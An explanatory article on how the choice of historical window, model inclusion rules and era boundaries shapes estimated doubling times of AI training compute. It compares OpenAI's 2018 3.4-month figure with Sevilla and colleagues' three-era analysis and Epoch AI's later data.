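# Choosing and weighting historical eras when fitting AI compute and hardware trends

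## What does a compute trend measure, and what does its start date change?

A computer trains an AI model by adjusting the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the number of these operations in one model's final training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.

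A compute trend is the rate at which training compute has risen from earlier models to later ones. Analysts usually express it as a doubling time, and their estimates range from 3.4 months to about two years, even though their data cover overlapping periods. These differences in growth rate compound quickly. In the table below, OOM stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

| Doubling time | OOMs a year | Yearly factor | Growth over five years |
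|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 4× | 1,024× |
| 20 months | 0.18 | 1.5× | 8× |

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The 90% interval for the annual growth rate is 4× to 6×.

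The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. OpenAI measured the compute used in a single training run because it expected this to track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends against counting the trial runs in which researchers tweak a design, partly because papers seldom report them. Yet final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research and development compute, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The trend also doesn't describe the industry's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, half the yearly factor for frontier training runs.

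### Estimating the compute of one model

Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, analysts have two methods.

They can count operations. A neural network handles each example in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so

training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × examples × epochs,

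where an epoch is one trip through the whole dataset. In transformers, the design behind current language models, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, and the formula shortens to 6 × parameters × examples × epochs.

Or they can start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large runs spread over many chips. Epoch prefers counting operations where the details allow, because utilisation is usually a guess.

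OpenAI estimated the compute used to train AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, both by counting operations and from hardware use. The count multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per forward pass, then by two because each step is two operations, and by three to cover the forward and backward passes. The hardware estimate used two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, running for five and a half days at 33% utilisation. Both calculations give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI's rounded results differ by about 7%.

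AlexNet's training compute is relatively easy to estimate. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a handful of models, the answers differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two to three. For models from before 2012, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Secrecy has since made the newest models hard to estimate too. Epoch AI now grades its entries by confidence, and its 90% bands range from a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates to a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones, such as GPT-4's.

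Compute estimates can depend heavily on what is counted. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system, which implies roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. A model table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times less. The estimates may differ because they count simulated games differently, since most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing against itself to generate data.

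Errors in compute estimates distort a growth rate most when they drift over time. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the trend line moves down but its slope does not change, while random errors widen the uncertainty. Among 22 models with utilisation estimates, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1× a year, so an analyst who assumed a constant 33% would understate growth by about 0.04 OOMs a year. That error is tolerable for a trend of 0.6 OOMs a year but serious for one of 0.17.

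### From a scatter of models to a rate

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate follows a straight line when its logarithm is plotted against time. The standard method is therefore a log-linear fit:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year.

Least squares finds the a and b that minimise the sum of squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The slope b is the growth rate in OOMs a year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀2 ÷ b, or 3.61 ÷ b. A slope of 0.7 gives a growth factor of 5 a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months. *Trends in AI* reports the current rate in all three forms.

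The uncertainty range for these figures is normally a bootstrap interval. From a dataset of, say, 98 models, a program draws 98 at random, allowing repeats, and refits the line. It does this a thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 90% or 95% of the slopes. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 on each draw, so that their intervals would include measurement error. The interval shows only how far the slope would move with a different draw of similar models, assuming a straight line and the same years.

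### A worked example with two growth rates

Suppose training compute grew by exactly 0.17 OOMs a year until 2010 and by exactly 0.63 from 2010 to 2022. These are close to the rates that Sevilla and colleagues found on either side of 2010. Suppose also that there is no scatter at all and that models appear evenly over time. An analyst in 2022 fits one straight line. If s is the share of the window that lies after the break, then

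fitted slope = old slope + (3s² − 2s³) × (new slope − old slope).

| First year of the fit | s | Weight on the new rate | Fitted slope (OOMs a year) | Doubling time | Implied growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 17.5 months | 11× |
| 1990 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 11.4 months | 38× |
| 2000 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 8.4 months | 143× |
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 5.7 months | 1,413× |

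All four analysts have perfect data on the same history, but only the last one finds the rate at which compute was growing in 2022. The 8.4-month doubling time doesn't match the growth rate in any year.

The weight in the formula depends on where a period falls in the window as well as on its share of the years. With evenly spaced data, a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the growth rates at each moment in the window, with the highest weight in the middle and zero weight at both ends. At a fraction u of the way through the window, the weight is 6u(1 − u), so the last fraction s of the window gets a total weight of 3s² − 2s³. The period after 2010, for example, fills 17% of the window that opens in 1952 but gets only 8% of the weight. The most recent growth, which a forecaster presumably cares about most, therefore has little effect on the slope until enough later years are added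 to the window to place it nearer the middle.

The 1952 fit is also 3.8 OOMs below the true value in 2022, so a forecast read directly from it would start about 6,000 times too low. Starting the projection from the latest actual model corrects the starting point, but the slope is still wrong.

Real models are not spread evenly over time. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counted 215 models from before 2010 in the institute's database and 3,306 from after. The larger number of recent models reduces the old ones' influence on a fit, but less than one might expect. Sevilla and colleagues' main fits used 19 models from before 2010 and 98 from later. With those proportions, and each group spread evenly within its own period, the 1952 fit in the example moves only from 17.5 to about 14.5 months. This is because the old models are decades away from most of the data, and least squares gives distant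 points a lot of leverage.

### Long windows and short ones

Real models scatter widely around any trend line, and a short window cannot average the scatter out, which is a reason not to always start the fit at the last break. If models arrive at a steady rate of r per year over T years, with a standard deviation of σ OOMs around the line, the standard error of the slope is σ × √(12 ÷ (rT³)). Because T is cubed, halving the window nearly triples the error.

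An Epoch AI update with data to May 2024 estimated that compute for notable models (those that met its criteria for citations, performance, historical importance or use) grew 4.1× a year from 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the 27 months from February 2022 alone, it estimated 4.4× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. The shorter window is more up to date, but its interval corresponds to doubling times from 3.4 to 20.5 months, a range that covers most of the disagreement among published estimates.

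A longer window reduces this noise but adds bias, the error that comes from averaging periods with different growth rates. The best window length depends on how much data there is. In the two-rate example, with a scatter of one OOM and two models a year, starting in 2008 instead of 2010 lowers the typical (root-mean-square) error in the slope from 0.059 to 0.053 OOMs a year, even though the two added years had a different growth rate. With eight models a year, the same extension raises the error from 0.029 to 0.035 because there was little noise to remove. This calculation requires the break date and both rates, which an analyst with real data doesn't know.

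### Which years, and which models

The slope also depends on which models enter the fit, an effect easily mistaken for that of the dates. In the same Epoch AI update, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024. Over the same years, it grew 5.3× a year for frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Under Epoch's earlier definition, which picked out models well above the average compute of their contemporaries, it grew only 3.7× a year. Over five years, the difference between 3.7× and 5.3× compounds to a factor of six. The exact cut-off for frontier models made little difference, with growth staying between 5.15× and 5.44× a year for anything from the top five to the top twenty.

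Compute for notable language models grew faster still, at 9.5× a year, but that rate is measured only from June 2017, so it depends on the choice of years as well as the choice of models. Epoch's interpretation is that language models were catching up: they started small, reached the frontier by about 2020, and then slowed to its pace. Extrapolating the faster growth would mean assuming that a one-time catch-up will continue.

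Another option is to fit only record-setters, models that used more training compute than every earlier model. Sevilla and colleagues advise caution because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate such a fit. After excluding two Go-playing systems, they had only 26 record-setters for the seventy years from 1952.

Even a fixed inclusion rule can select different kinds of models in different decades. Small, little-cited models are easy to find from recent years but not from the 1970s, so a growing database may add small models mainly at the recent end and flatten the trend line. The citation threshold for notable models has also risen, from 1,000 in the 2024 update to 5,000 now.

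The best-known division of this history, by Sevilla and colleagues, uses data through early 2022 and has three eras: a Pre Deep Learning Era from 1952 to 2010, a Deep Learning Era from 2010, and a Large-Scale Era from late 2015. The 2010 boundary separates models only by date, but the 2015 boundary also separates them by size. The Large-Scale Era contains only exceptionally large systems, and the Deep Learning trend continues alongside it.

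## How did OpenAI arrive at a doubling every 3.4 months?

The 3.4-month figure is almost four years older than that division into three eras and is based on far fewer models. It comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on 16 May 2018. They plotted 15 results, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its chess-playing successor AlphaZero in late 2017, and fitted a single line to them.

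OpenAI included a result in its fit if it was fairly well known, used a lot of compute for its time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. The second condition has the largest effect on the slope. OpenAI listed several influential papers that had needed little compute, including the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but left them out of the fit. That model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) AlphaGo Zero, four months later, took about 20,000 times as much. On a line from AlexNet to the transformer paper, compute would double every 14 months.

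OpenAI did not apply the rule strictly. Its chart includes DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games with about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. A low point early in the window makes the fitted line steeper. The post's appendix includes compute calculations for 11 of the 15 models, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. A least-squares fit to those 12 models gives a doubling time of 3.3 months (90% confidence interval: 2.5 to 4.8 months), which rises to 3.6 months without DQN.

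The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and some early responses use that number. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after the post, reproduces the original wording and a chart caption with a fitted doubling time of 3.43 months, so the change to 3.4 looks like a rounding correction. OpenAI also changed the doubling time it assumed for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, from 18 months to two years. This lowered the growth that Moore's law alone would have produced since 2012 from 12× to 7×.

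Amodei and Hernandez saw four eras in their chart, which they described by the hardware in use:

- **Before 2012**, researchers seldom trained on graphics chips (GPUs), so any of the results on the chart would have been hard to achieve.
- **From 2012 to 2014**, most results used one to eight GPUs and 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
- **From 2014 to 2016**, large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Splitting the data across still more chips brought diminishing returns.
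- **From 2016 to 2017**, new methods let many more chips work on one problem. They included very large batches of examples, automated searches for network designs, and the self-play approach of AlphaGo Zero. Specialised chips such as Google's TPUs also helped.

The 3.4-month line runs straight through the last three of these eras, as if they had a common growth rate.

Most of the growth came from buying or renting more chips. In a 2023 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?*, Hernandez attributed a factor of about 8 (3 doublings) to Moore's law and a factor of about 37,000 (15 doublings) to higher spending.

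### How much the endpoints decide

The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.35 months. Including the other 13 results on the chart changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a month.

The same arithmetic works for other pairs of models on the chart, using OpenAI's compute figures (and the midpoint where it gives two).

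| From | To | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition), December 2015 | 39 | 49× | 6.9 months |
| AlexNet | Xception (image recognition), October 2016 | 49 | 890× | 5.0 months |
| AlexNet | Google's Neural Machine Translation, September 2016 | 48 | 14,000× | 3.5 months |
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 61 | 300,000× | 3.4 months |
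| Deep Speech 2 | AlphaGo Zero | 22 | 6,800× | 1.7 months |

Starting the fit at AlexNet excludes the earlier decades of slow growth. A later start would have given a much shorter doubling time, because growth was also uneven after 2012, with roughly two-thirds of the doublings in the last 22 months of the period.

OpenAI's window ends at AlphaGo Zero, the top of that late burst. Ending it a year earlier, at Xception, would have given a doubling time of five months. The compute estimate for the translation system, which seems to support the faster rate, includes a large guess. OpenAI multiplied the compute of the published experiments by about 32 to allow for the production model's much larger dataset. Without that factor, compute doubles every 5.5 months from AlexNet to the translation system.

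An error in an endpoint directly changes the calculated rate. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time changes by only about 0.2 months. But Epoch AI's much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero would leave only 10.4 doublings and raise the doubling time to almost six months.

### Adding results back to 1959

In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum that extended the data back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten added papers, including those on TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and LeNet-5, an early system for reading handwritten digits. Compute in these older results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, until the 3.4-month trend began around 2012. The booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in the data, but the addendum covers only systems that learn from data, so it omits the expert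 systems that attracted much of the early investment.

The older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, partly because many of the papers omit details of the computers used. These errors have little effect on the two-year doubling time because the period is so long. At that rate, compute grows by about eight orders of magnitude in 53 years, so a tenfold error in the first or last point would change the doubling time only to 21 or 27 months. A tenfold error in the AlphaGo Zero estimate would change the modern doubling time proportionally more, from 3.4 months to 2.8 or 4.1.

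The addendum also shows how much the 3.4-month figure depends on starting in 2012. If compute doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012 and then 18.2 more times by AlphaGo Zero, it doubled about 45 times in 58 years, or once every 16 months on average. OpenAI reported two rates instead of this average, split where its two datasets meet.

### How long could spending keep up?

Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term. They pointed to new AI chips and to methods of parallel training that could be combined, and they inferred from a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year that absolute limits were still far away. But they did not forecast that the trend would last. They wrote that past trends cannot show how long it will continue, that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and that physics would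 limit their efficiency.

OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. Going from $5 million to the world's entire hardware budget of $1 trillion is a factor of 200,000, less than the growth OpenAI's post had just reported for the previous five years. At constant prices, a doubling every 3.4 months would use up that budget in another five years.

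Carey made this kind of calculation in July 2018. He put the compute cost of the AlphaGo Zero project at about $10 million and assumed that the price of a unit of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company prepared to spend $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, could follow the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could follow it for five or six years by spending $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Even hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years. Carey made a small error when converting doubling times to costs, and correcting it means that spending would reach these limits three to six months sooner.

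Even these upper bounds were hard to reconcile with some public uses of the trend. Carey quotes Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey estimated that private companies would drop out of the trend before then.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog that he revised in February 2019, Garfinkel accepted the growth rate but questioned the inference that very capable AI must be closer than people had thought. Observers already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they realised, each doubling must have produced less improvement than they had assumed. Faster growth was also harder to sustain, so progress might soon slow. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising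 research inputs as a reason for pessimism. He added that the data cover only the best-funded projects, so they may be of little use for judging what most researchers can do.

A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, grants that the trend must end soon but disputes the pessimism. It mainly argues that nobody can measure AI capability precisely, so the news about compute might mean that systems were already more capable than they looked. It also argues that the absolute amount of compute is important, because the later slowdown would matter less if training runs passed the amount a human brain uses before spending ran out. In the comments, a reader asked whether Garfinkel would be right if there were a trusted measure of the distance to human-level AI. The post's author agreed that he would, provided people had known roughly where AI stood on that measure and how fast it was advancing.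 The disagreement is therefore about whether to forecast from observed progress or from total compute, and a better estimate of the doubling time would not settle it.

In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez said that the fast trend might look like an aberration a century from now, and that Moore's law was the more interesting trend for anyone thinking decades ahead. By 2023 he thought growth in spending on the largest models had slowed from about 8× a year to between 2× and 4×.

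### The record after AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, extended OpenAI's chart with seven later models and found that the trend had stopped around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Sevilla and colleagues, describing this work, report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A run on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and would probably have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

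This finding depended on a few uncertain estimates, above all the one for AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, high enough for the trend to have roughly continued. It assumed that DeepMind, AlphaStar's developer, had trained 600 agents for 14 days each on 16 TPUs. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's announcement, since new agents had joined over the 14 days and older ones had stopped learning. Using the later *Nature* paper, which described 12 agents training for 44 days, he got 2 × 10²³. A reader then pointed out that he had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them, which lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². Each correction made the stall look more severe, and together they lowered the estimate by a factor of 40.

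Another commenter relayed a suggestion that disruptions to supply and demand had caused part of the stall, in which case it might be temporary. The choice of window is another possible explanation. AlphaGo Zero is the last point in OpenAI's window and the starting level for Lyzhov's comparison. If it was unusually large for its time, it made growth before 2018 look too fast and growth afterwards look too slow. Calculated from the endpoints alone, the 1.5-fold increase from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 gives a doubling time of more than four years. Multiplying OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase by the same 1.5 extends the comparison from AlexNet to GPT-3 and gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. Tests of whether the AlphaGo systems belong on the trend can help determine where an era begins.

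### From a growth rate to US GDP

The 3.4-month rate remained in use after Lyzhov's post. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extrapolated it to estimate when training the largest model would become unaffordable.

The report prices compute at Google's cloud rate for its TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, assuming the chips always run at their advertised maximum speed. This estimate is deliberately low. It puts GPT-3 at $1.65 million, though the report considers $4.6 million more likely. Its trend line reaches just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million for one model. The report then compares the projected cost with the costs of large public projects and with US GDP, which it assumes will grow 3% a year.

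| Projected cost of the largest training run passes | Price of compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | constant | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | constant | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at its share of GDP (about $450 billion) | constant | October 2024 |
| US GDP | constant | June 2026 |
| US GDP | halves every four years | November 2026 |
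| US GDP | halves every two years | May 2027 |

Chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need all of those chips for their whole working lives. Even if there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, that date would be only a year later.

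Lohn and Musser used these dates to show that the trend had to break. They expected it to break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days where their trend line projected 20,000. They therefore advised governments to put more effort into attracting and training researchers and less into outspending rivals on compute, and not to treat computing power as the main form of support for academic AI.

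The report is inconsistent about the growth rate. It describes the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, but it also says compute grew 600,000× between those models, which over 92 months is a doubling every 4.8 months. The level of the trend line is also uncertain. A 3.4-month trend starting from AlphaGo Zero's compute would have reached a million petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, 19 months earlier than Lohn and Musser's line did.

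The report's sensitivity tests varied the price of compute and the supply of chips, neither of which moved the dates by more than about a year. They did not vary the growth rate, which matters far more. If the cost of the largest run started at GPT-3's $1.65 million and doubled every six months, with the report's other assumptions unchanged, it would not pass US GDP until about the middle of 2032. Sevilla and colleagues published a six-month doubling time in February 2022, one month after the report.

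## How did a larger dataset give a doubling every six months?

Sevilla and colleagues compiled compute estimates for 123 models, compared with the 15 that OpenAI had plotted. They found that training compute had doubled every 5.6 or 5.7 months since the start of deep learning, rather than every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had estimated. In a summary for Epoch AI's website, they added that many analyses relying on OpenAI's figure had overestimated the speed of change by a factor of about two.

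The extra models explain little of the difference. Over the years OpenAI covered, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. It rises to 5.7 months only when the fit is extended to early 2022.

### What went into the fit

Sevilla and colleagues included a model only if it learns from data and its paper reports experiments and advances the state of the art. The model also had to meet at least one test of importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major improvement on earlier results, or use in a notable product or setting. The team relied on its own judgement for models from 2020 onward, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

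Unlike OpenAI's rule, these criteria do not include compute, so the main trend describes milestone models as a group rather than just those trained with the most compute.

Many papers left out details needed to estimate compute. The estimates therefore often relied on the assumption that chips ran at 10% of their advertised speed, and sometimes on a guess at the type of chip from the year of publication.

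The random factors between ½ and 2 that they applied in the bootstrap widen the intervals by less than 2%. These factors are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and have a standard deviation of 0.17 OOMs, while the models scatter around the trend line by an OOM or more. The method treats every error as independent, so the intervals would not show the bias from assuming fixed utilisation while actual utilisation rose.

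The study excluded models with unusually little compute, defined as those whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within 18 months of them. This removed five models (seven, according to one caption), many of them from new areas such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. The study kept unusually large models because they were of most interest. Dropping low points near the end of a window makes the fitted line steeper, although five models out of more than a hundred cannot change it much.

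### Three growth rates

The main results table in the paper gives each era its own fit.

| Era | Years fitted | Models | Fitted compute, start to end (FLOP) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep Learning, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
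| Large-Scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 4 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²³ | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The middle row contains a mistake. Twelve years of doubling every 5.7 months would take 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²², not 2 × 10¹⁸. A more detailed table in the same paper has the regular-scale line ending at 2 × 10²², with a doubling time of 5.6 months and a much narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months. The endpoint and interval in the main table appear to be left over from a fit that stopped around 2016. The paper's range of "4 to 9 months" for the doubling time in the Deep Learning Era therefore probably overstates the uncertainty in the full data.

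The paper is also inconsistent about the years before 2010, with a doubling time of 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the table and 18 in the conclusion. This matters less, since all three are within the interval and close to Moore's law. Nineteen models spread over 58 years are too few to distinguish between them.

Sevilla and colleagues also wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years gives a factor of only about 40 million. The larger number presumably comes from comparing small models from 2010 with the biggest ones of 2021, so it reflects both growth over time and the difference between typical and exceptional models.

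The pooled rate also combines different fields. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models, every 6.0 for vision models and every 6.8 for a group of smaller fields. For the 13 game-playing systems, the estimate is 4.5 months, but the 95% interval is wide enough to include shrinking compute. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend in games. That complicates the three-era scheme, because the Large-Scale Era opens with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and several other early systems in that era also play games.

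A September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still shows the compute of notable models doubling roughly every six months since 2010.

### How the authors picked the large-scale models

Sevilla and colleagues first looked at the chart and decided which models seemed to belong to a separate, higher trend. They then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce their choices. The rule they settled on takes the logarithm of a model's compute, subtracts the average for models published within two years of it, and divides by the standard deviation of that group. From 2016 onward, a model that scores 0.76 or more counts as large-scale. (Another passage gives the comparison window as 18 months.)

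Applying a rule like this will label some models large-scale whether or not they form a distinct group. In a normal distribution, 22% of cases lie at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. Sevilla and colleagues classify 19 of 79 models from 2016 to 2022, or 24%, as large-scale in their main fits.

They tested the threshold by lowering it, which moved more models into the large-scale group. These are the results for 2016 to 2022, with 95% intervals in brackets.

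| Threshold | Large-scale models | Doubling time | Regular-scale models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) | 63 | 6.0 months (4.6–8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) | 57 | 6.0 months (4.6–8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) | 51 | 6.7 months (4.9–9.9) |

The growth rates barely change when the cut-off moves. But the test does not show that there are two groups to separate. If there were, few models should fall near the boundary, yet 12 of the 83 score between 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as expected from a bell curve. The authors name 13 systems that could reasonably belong to either group, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E.

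The two growth rates also can't both last. The large-scale line is more than 1,000 times higher than the regular-scale line at the start of 2016, but about 30 times higher by February 2022. If both rates continued, the lines would meet around 2027, which is impossible when one group is defined as using more compute than the other.

Sevilla and colleagues suggest several causes for the slower growth of large-scale models. One is the chip shortage of 2020–22, when graphics chips sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times their list price. Another is that splitting a huge model across many machines takes specialised engineers. Budgets may also have reached their limit, and companies may have kept their largest models secret. They also accept that the slowdown may be noise, because they had data on so few large models.

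The selection rule could also contribute. A model from early 2022 is compared only with older, generally smaller models, so it passes the threshold more easily than a model from 2018. Extra modest-sized models at the end of the window would flatten the large-scale line.

A fit to record-setting models avoids the threshold. Their compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, though the accompanying text gives one year for the later period. Excluding AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master lowers the later figure to 7.5 months, so growth hardly slowed. But the level of compute jumped between the two periods, from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the end of the earlier line to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at the start of the later one.

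This jump is the paper's best evidence that something changed suddenly around 2015, but a fuller list of models makes the jump look less sudden. Epoch AI now lists SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the first version of AlphaGo, from ten months later, at 3.8 × 10²⁰. From SNM-skip to Google's Neural Machine Translation system in September 2016, the record rose 22-fold in 22 months. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to the ordinary Deep Learning rate.

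Sevilla and colleagues call the three-era division one of their more speculative contributions. They say that without inside knowledge of the companies, it is hard to tell whether the largest projects were a different kind of model or just the continuation of a trend. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* has since replaced the 0.76 rule with the top-ten definition of frontier models, partly because that definition is less sensitive to outliers.

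### Refitting OpenAI's years

An appendix to the 2022 paper compares its results directly with OpenAI's. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their own data from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, then from AlphaZero to February 2022, and then over the whole span. (Their text dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but their table has 2017, which must be right because OpenAI's post came out in May 2018.)

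| | All models | Regular-scale models | Large-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, AlexNet to AlphaZero | 3.7 months (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 months (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 months (2.1–3.5), from September 2015 |
| Doubling time, AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 months (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 months (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 months (5.4–14.6) |
| Doubling time, whole span | 5.7 months (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 months (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 months (7.8–27.2), from September 2015 |
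| Level in December 2017 on the earlier line | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Level in December 2017 on the later line | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |

In the first column, the years OpenAI studied give almost the same doubling time that OpenAI found, even with 31 models instead of 15 and a different rule for choosing them. The years after AlphaZero give a doubling time of 4.5 months. But fitting all the years together gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone.

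A single fit gives a doubling every six months, slower than the rate in either period, because the trend lines for the two periods do not connect. The earlier line reaches 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, but the later line begins that month at 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. If compute had doubled every 3.7 months until then and every 4.5 months afterwards without this drop, a single fit would give about 4.0 months.

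The slope of a line through all 93 models depends mainly on how far the later models, as a group, lie above the earlier ones. The earlier line passes through about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at its midpoint in spring 2015, and the later line through about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at its midpoint in January 2020. Compute grows about 700-fold in the 56 months between those midpoints, doubling every 6.0 months.

If models are spread evenly within each period, a least-squares fit gives about three-quarters of the weight to this comparison between the groups and the rest to growth inside the two periods. The weighted doubling time is 5.3 months. The remaining gap to 5.7 months probably comes from rounding in the published levels and from uneven release dates.

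The 20-fold drop in the fitted level at the end of 2017 does not mean that companies cut their training runs by that much, because fitted lines are least certain at their ends. The drop is 1.3 OOMs, and the scatter implied by the published fits gives it a standard error of roughly 0.6 OOMs, so it is about two standard errors from zero. That would be moderately strong evidence of a real break if someone had picked the date in advance for unrelated reasons. But the date is simply where OpenAI's chart ends, just after a series of exceptionally large Go-playing systems that pull up the end of the earlier line.

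The drop disappears when Sevilla and colleagues split the data at the start of 2016 instead. Compute for all models then doubles every 5.3 months before the split and every 6.7 months after it, and the fitted level rises about threefold at the join, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The pooled doubling time from 2010, 5.6 months, now lies between the two, as one would expect.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends mixed together?

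Sevilla and colleagues consider two explanations for their disagreement with OpenAI. Compute may have followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months after that. Or a separate trend of large-scale models may have split off in late 2015, in which case OpenAI combined the two trends and overestimated the growth rate.

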